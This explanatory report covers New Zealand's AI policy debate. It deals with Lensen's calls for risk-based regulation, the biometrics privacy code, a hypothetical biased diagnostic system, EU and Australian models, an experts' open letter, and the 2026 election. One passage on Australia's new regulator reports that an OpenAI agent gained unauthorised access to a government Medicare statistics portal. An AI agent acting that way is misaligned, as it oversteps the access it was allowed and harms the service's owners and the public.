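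The best reply to Lensen is the Biometric Processing Privacy Code 2025, the Privacy Act code that MBIE mentioned in its letter to him. The code took effect in November 2025 for new uses of biometrics, and organisations already using them were given more time to comply. It covers automated systems that recognise or classify people by features such as their face or voice. Before using one, an organisation must have good grounds to think that it is necessary, will work, and has benefits that justify the intrusion on privacy. That assessment must include the effects on Māori. The code also restricts using biometrics to infer people's emotions or sort them by characteristics such as ethnicity.

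The code is close to what Lensen asked for, because it puts a duty on the organisation before anyone is harmed, and New Zealand introduced it without an AI Act. But it covers only one family of technologies, and does not apply to a lender that scores applicants from their spending records. Enforcement is also limited, because the Commissioner cannot fine an organisation simply for breaching the code. Someone who is harmed can still complain, and may eventually win damages from the Human Rights Review Tribunal.

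### A worked example from healthcare

Lensen's hypothetical healthcare example shows why it matters whether action comes before or after harm. In the version he gave The Spinoff, a promising diagnostic system enters New Zealand hospitals and seems to work, until it turns out that its developer did not train it on Māori and Pasifika populations. Suppose the system catches 90% of cases of a disease among the patients its developer tested, but only 75% among Māori. It would then miss 250 of every 1,000 Māori patients with the disease, instead of 100.

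Before a hospital starts using an AI system, New Zealand law requires little that specifically addresses the risk of it performing poorly on Māori patients. When the strategy came out, rules under the Medicines Act 1981 required suppliers to notify the government of a medical device, but they did not need approval to sell it. Parliament passed a law in 2023 that would have required approval before sale, but repealed it in 2024 before it took effect. Patients have a legal right to care of an appropriate standard and to the information a reasonable patient would expect. A hospital that never asked how the system performed on Māori might breach the first of these rights, but neither right explicitly requires anyone to test this.

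A patient whose diagnosis was missed can complain to the Health and Disability Commissioner, who can investigate and find the hospital at fault. The public accident compensation scheme may also pay for her treatment and lost earnings without proof of fault. In exchange, the law generally bars her from suing for compensation over an injury the scheme covers. This probably leaves her better off than a patient who must fund a lawsuit, but it also removes much of the financial threat that might otherwise make a developer or hospital test more carefully.

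All of these remedies start with someone noticing a problem, which is difficult in this example. The system misses 10% of cases even when it works as advertised, so each patient's missed diagnosis looks like ordinary bad luck. Only someone who compared results across ethnic groups would notice the other 150 missed diagnoses.

A duty to test would require that comparison before the system reached patients. To detect a gap of this size reliably, a hospital would need about 100 confirmed cases from each group. Finding them would be manageable for a common disease but could take years for a rare one, and Māori would reasonably want a say in how the hospital used their data. Delay could also harm patients. If doctors working alone catch only 70% of cases among Māori patients, the flawed system would still help those patients, while widening the gap with everyone else. A sensible rule might therefore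 let the hospital go ahead if it knew about the gap, told its doctors and monitored the results. Parliament could put such a duty in medical device law, as officials were considering when they drafted the strategy, or in a general AI law. Voluntary guidance can only recommend that a hospital or supplier do the test.

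## Lensen's proposals for regulation and how others responded

### First reactions in July 2025

Simon Bridges, chief executive of the Auckland Business Chamber, told RNZ on launch day that the strategy "cuts through the fog" and would give smaller firms the confidence to start using AI. Richard Wagstaff, president of the Council of Trade Unions, said a light-touch approach would do nothing to protect workers. He expected AI to displace clerical and administrative staff in particular, and wanted the government to help them retrain. He also warned that employers could use AI to watch staff, measure their output and manage them automatically, a danger Lensen had not mentioned.

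Other critics thought there was too little in the strategy to argue about. Collin Bjork, a senior lecturer in communication at Massey University, told the Science Media Centre that it was a "nothing burger". He said the government had mostly pointed to policies and spending already under way and relied on laws that were partly out of date. Mace (2025), in *Govt’s AI ‘strategy’ is nothing of the sort, says tech sector*, reported that leading figures in the technology industry also found it short on specifics and measurable goals. MBIE had cut the measures of success that were in its May draft.

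Adrian Clark, an associate professor of product design at the University of Canterbury, was more favourable. He told the Science Media Centre that concentrating on adoption was sensible, although he thought New Zealand could still compete internationally in research on non-generative AI. But he too wanted more detail on how the government would respond to worries about ethics and AI replacing workers.

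Many others agreed with Lensen that the strategy lacked substance, but fewer supported his proposals for regulation. The government could have addressed much of the industry's complaint by adding targets and a budget, without new rules.

### The European model

Lensen's model for risk-based regulation is the European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024. The European Commission, which proposes EU laws and helps enforce them, describes four levels of risk:

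| Level | Example | Main requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable | Social scoring, which rates people on their everyday behaviour | Banned | February 2025 |
| High | Software that sorts job applicants' CVs | Risk assessment, good-quality data, activity logs and human oversight | December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products |
| Transparency | A chatbot | People must know that they are dealing with a machine | August 2026 |
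| Minimal or none | A spam filter | No new rules | Not applicable |

Most AI systems in use in the EU are in the lowest-risk group. In *New AI strategy is long on 'economic opportunity'*, his university's reprint of his July article, Lensen (2025) called the EU's system a "mature approach" that would not slow productivity much. He mistakenly gave "AI hacking" as an example of a banned use, but it is not among the nine practices on the Commission's list.

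The high-risk level matters most to Lensen's argument because it covers the decisions he worries about. The Commission's examples include credit scoring, CV-sorting and using facial recognition to identify a shoplifter. A company would have to assess a credit-scoring system's risks and check the quality of its data before putting it on the market. That would make it easier to prove discrimination under New Zealand's Human Rights Act.

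Lensen told the Science Media Centre that the Act was a good starting point for New Zealand but that "we don't need to have something so complex". In November 2025 he told The Spinoff that Parliament could apply the Act's general principle by amending existing laws, and he named the Official Information Act, the Bill of Rights Act, the Fair Trading Act and copyright law.

Lensen and Cabinet both prefer amending existing law to writing an AI Act, so their positions are closer than his call for "clear legislation" suggests. They disagree mainly about timing. Lensen would amend the laws now, based on a judgement about which uses are dangerous, while the government would wait for a problem to appear. One practical difficulty with his approach is that the laws he named cover different people and serve different purposes, so Parliament would have to work out what "high risk" means in each, whereas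 a single act could define it once for everyone.

### What happened to the foreign models

In the July article, Lensen praised the EU because it had "stood fast against lobbying to delay" its rules. Four months later, the European Commission proposed a delay. Member states announced their final approval in a June 2026 Council of the EU press release, *Artificial Intelligence*. The rules for high-risk systems had been due to apply on 2 August 2026. They will now apply to stand-alone systems, such as CV-sorting software, in December 2027 and to AI built into products in August 2028. The Commission says companies first need technical standards and other help to comply.

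The part of the Act that Lensen most wants to borrow has therefore not been tried. Nobody can yet measure whether it reduces discrimination or how much it slows adoption, so his prediction about productivity remains a guess. The Act's first bans, however, have applied since February 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission's AI Office has been able to fine companies that break the rules for general-purpose models.

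From December 2026, the same EU amendment also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. Mudgway had pointed to such "nudify" apps in her comments on the open letter. The EU's ban targets the software that makes these images, while McClure's deepfake bill would have helped prosecutors pursue people who share them.

A second model was the set of mandatory guardrails Australia was proposing for high-risk AI, which McGavin, Lensen's business partner, had recommended to the Science Media Centre in September 2025. The Australian government dropped them on 2 December 2025. Goldenfein, Parker and Weatherall (2025) called this "a major reversal" in *Australia’s national AI plan has just been released*. Reuters (2025) reported in *Australia rolls out AI roadmap, steps back from tougher rules* that Australia would rely on existing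 laws to manage emerging risks, much as New Zealand does. Unlike New Zealand, Australia also promised an AI Safety Institute, with A$30 million to help deal with specific harms.

Australia changed direction again in July 2026, when Prime Minister Anthony Albanese published a release titled *AI in Australia's interests*. He announced an Office of AI in his department and national standards that he expected to put into law early in 2027. Much of the detail concerned large data centres, which would have to underwrite their own new power supply and pay the full cost of connecting to the grid. He also promised that companies would not be able to train AI on Australian creative work without the artist's control.

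In November, Australia also announced an AI safety regulator. White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*, described this as a response to an incident in June, when an OpenAI agent gained unauthorised access to a government service that reports Medicare statistics. Developers of frontier models, the most capable kind, would have to strengthen their security, assess risks and report incidents to the government. Albanese said the standards would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, according to AP's *Australia To Launch AI Safety Regulator After OpenAI's Breach of Government Portal* (2026).

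These plans are stricter than anything New Zealand has proposed, but unlike the guardrails McGavin admired, they mostly concern data centres and the companies that build the largest models. As announced, they would do little to help someone who is refused a loan because of a biased system.

### The open letter

Lensen and his co-authors published their letter on 1 September 2025. The Science Media Centre names Lensen, McGavin and Mudgway as the authors, but two of the signatories, Knott and Michael Daubs, attributed it to Lensen and McGavin alone.

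Reports also differ on who was meant to receive it. IDM's *NZ Experts Demand Urgent AI Regulation* gives the addressees as Christopher Luxon, the prime minister, and Chris Hipkins, the leader of the opposition, and Knott said the same. RNZ's *Experts send open letter to govt calling for better AI regulation* (2025) mentions only the government, and interest.co.nz has "political leaders". IDM's version is the most specific and fits what the letter asked for. On the sign-up form, *Endorsement of NZ's AI Experts Call for Bipartisan AI Regulation*, the organisers listed two requests:

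- a bipartisan effort to produce AI regulation based on managing risk
- a national body to oversee AI

More than 20 experts had signed at the launch. By 4 November, The Spinoff counted more than 500 signatures, including those of academics, members of the public and the Green Party's co-leaders, Chlöe Swarbrick and Marama Davidson. Anyone could sign without giving an email address, so the larger number indicates public support rather than the number of experts who signed.

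The experts who signed differed on what kind of law they wanted. Knott, a professor of artificial intelligence at Lensen's university, told the Science Media Centre that New Zealand does not need "a home-grown 'AI Act'" to govern how multinational companies develop AI. He thought coalitions of countries were better placed to do that, and that New Zealand's own laws should deal with how people use AI within the country. Lensen's examples also mostly concern use, so their positions are closer than Knott's remark might suggest. McGavin was content with either a standalone act or a revision of existing law, provided it suited New Zealand and gave proper weight to the Treaty.

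Knott fully supported the oversight body for two reasons. First, many countries have AI safety or security institutes, which increasingly talk to one another, and without one New Zealand misses some of those discussions. In his July 2025 seminar talk, Knott noted that New Zealand also did not attend that year's international AI summit. Second, the body could spot where AI changes the effect of an ordinary bill. His example was the Fair Digital News Bargaining Bill, which would make search engines negotiate with New Zealand news providers over the use of their content. Google now puts AI summaries of that content above its search results, so fewer readers click through to the news sites. This made the bill partly about AI, but neither side of Parliament had properly recognised the change.

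Other signatories had their own emphases. Daubs, a media scholar at the University of Otago who used to work on digital policy for the Department of Internal Affairs, wanted binding, risk-based law that gives people a means of redress. Olivia Erdelyi, a law lecturer at the University of Canterbury, recommended international technical standards alongside the EU Act. She warned that too much, too little or the wrong type of regulation would hold back the economy. Kevin Shedlock, a computer scientist at Lensen's university, wanted any rules to rest on shared governance with Māori as a Treaty partner.

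Joshua Yuvaraj, a law lecturer at the University of Auckland, was the most cautious. He warned that companies might leave countries with restrictive rules for permissive ones, much as they move to places with low taxes. He thought that different parts of society would probably need different types of regulation, and that better-informed policymaking was more urgent.

The letter is therefore good evidence that a range of specialists found the government's approach inadequate. It is weaker evidence that they supported any particular replacement, because "risk management-based AI regulation" is broad enough to cover most of what they wanted.

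### The government's case

No minister appears to have answered Lensen or the letter directly. The closest thing to a reply is a speech Reti gave on 10 September 2025, nine days after the letter came out. He argued that regulating hypothetical harms risks stifling innovation, and that existing law can respond when real ones appear.

The argument is stronger than its critics tend to acknowledge. A legislature that acts early has to guess which uses will prove dangerous and what a company can reasonably do about them. If it guesses wrong, firms pay to comply with rules that protect nobody, while new harms fall outside the definitions. Events abroad since the speech give this some support. The EU postponed its high-risk rules because the standards that companies needed were not ready, and had to amend its Act to deal with sexual deepfake apps. Australia designed guardrails and then abandoned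 them. A small country that waits can learn from such mistakes at little expense. Large companies may also be more willing to leave a market of five million people than to redesign their products for it.

Reti's argument is weak where it relies on the word "hypothetical". In the Science Media Centre's round-up, Lensen said that AI harm was "already occurring", and he was right about sexual deepfakes. The images in the Auckland case date from 2024, before the strategy existed. Reti's argument is more persuasive for biased lending and hiring, where evidence from New Zealand is scarce.

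His second claim, that existing law can respond, depends on the government changing the law promptly when it falls short. The Privacy Commissioner's biometrics code supports the claim, but the gap in the law on deepfakes counts against it. The EU adopted its ban on nudify apps about seven months after proposing its package of amendments. Waiting for evidence is defensible only if someone is responsible for looking for it and acting on it. That is a reason to support the letter's second request, even for someone who rejects the first.

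### An Office of AI

Lensen gave more attention to institutions in 2026. After Albanese set up the Australian office, Lensen said in The Spinoff's *If AI is about to upend everything, where’s all the AI policy?* (2026) that an equivalent in New Zealand was an "obvious" move and "an easy win that doesn't cost a lot". The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* describes the Australian office as coordinating work across government agencies to design the new standards and put them into law. Such an office would not by itself provide the "well-resourced enforcement" that Lensen asked for in July 2025.

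Gehan Gunasekara, a privacy law specialist at the University of Auckland, told The Spinoff that such an office could come before the rules. He said New Zealand had created its privacy commissioner in 1991, two years before its privacy law took effect. He also wanted a high-level group to consider regulation and take public submissions, because Parliament was passing "ad hoc legislation about whatever might win votes".

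Lensen also argued that New Zealand's trading partners "all have some version of AI regulations" and that the country looked out of touch without its own. He said it could "copy their homework", which would make compliance easier for large technology companies, and then add what it needed on the Treaty, data sovereignty and its own population. Compliance would be easier if New Zealand adopted rules that companies already follow elsewhere. But in August 2026 there was less to copy than he implied. The EU had just postponed its high-risk rules, Australia had not yet legislated, and a year earlier Lensen himself had listed Japan and Singapore among the most relaxed countries. Aligning with the EU would also be quite different from aligning with Australia, whose plans are largely about data centres and frontier developers.

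By September the international debate had turned to whether countries should slow AI development. Mitchell (2026), in *New Zealand academics call for AI office as fears grow*, quoted Lensen as saying he would "love to see" a global agreement but found it hard to imagine in the present political climate. He compared the problem with those addressed by the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, which worked because there was a clear alternative to the harmful chemicals and switching was relatively cheap, and the Paris Agreement, whose aim on warming countries had failed to meet. He suggested that New Zealand work with other middle-sized powers. Mudgway was wary of centring the discussion on frontier models, because sexual deepfakes harm people without any further advance in AI.

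Lensen also told Mitchell that New Zealanders' distrust of AI was "a good thing", and that the country should present itself as a nation of "critical and responsible adopters". The government, which uses the phrase "sophisticated adopters", differs from Lensen over how suspicious New Zealand should be of other countries' models.

### Party policies and the 2026 election

At the start of August 2026 only the Greens had released any AI policy for the election, according to The Spinoff. They proposed halting new consents for data centres for one year to give the government time to regulate the centres. Swarbrick said the party had put this first because data centres affect communities immediately, and that more policy would follow.

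A National spokesperson defended the party's record, telling The Spinoff that it had aimed to "reduce barriers to AI adoption", provide clear guidance and promote responsible use, and that it would say more during the campaign. Luxon had recently urged a business audience in Rotorua to use Anthropic's Claude. Nicola Willis, the finance minister, hoped AI would help make up for 8,700 public service jobs the government planned to cut. ACT would not say whether it would release an AI policy, and New Zealand First did not respond.

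Labour published its AI Action Plan on 9 September. In the Labour Party's *Labour will make AI work for New Zealanders* (2026), Hipkins said the country could not leave it to big international technology companies to decide how AI shapes its future. RNZ's *Labour promises to set up AI regulator, copyright rules if elected* (2026) and Mitchell (2026), in *Labour unveils AI plan with tougher rules in New Zealand*, set out the main measures:

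- an Office of AI to coordinate policy across government
- an online safety regulator within the Department of Internal Affairs
- copyright rules that ensure creators are paid
- rules for data centres, which would have to secure their own renewable energy
- "clear expectations" for the public service on human oversight, accountability and privacy
- help for schools, small businesses and community groups that use AI

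The office partly meets the letter's request for an oversight body. On regulation, however, the plan looks more like Australia's approach than the letter's. It addresses particular subjects, such as copyright and electricity, whereas the letter proposed rules for all uses of AI, graded by risk. Labour's demand that data centres pay for their own power and connections closely matches what Albanese had announced eight weeks earlier.

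After the election, no party could carry out its policy alone. MacManus (2026), in *The final 2026 election results are in, but who actually won?*, reported the official count of 27 November. National, ACT and New Zealand First won 65 of the 130 seats, one short of a majority. Labour, the Greens and Te Pāti Māori won 58, and the centrist Opportunity Party won seven. Labour and its allies could not reach a majority even with Opportunity's support, so Labour has no clear path to carrying out its plan in government.

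Reuters' *New Zealand’s ruling coalition falls short of majority in election final count* (2026) concluded that Luxon would need Opportunity to stay in power. He had promised during the campaign not to work with the party, but two days after the result he met its leader, Qiulae Wong, in what his office called a "constructive" meeting. In *Untangling the spider’s web of coalition negotiations* (1 December 2026), Chapman wrote that Luxon might have to mediate between Opportunity, ACT and New Zealand First, whose policies conflict in several places.

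Opportunity's view on regulating AI is unclear. Edwards (2026), in *Opportunity Party names election candidates*, reported in March that the party was promising policies on fostering start-ups, improving productivity and "harnessing AI". That sounds closer to the government's language than to Lensen's, but the party could want both to harness AI and to regulate it. Oliver (2026), in *Kingmaker or spoiler?*, thought a new government was unlikely before the new year.
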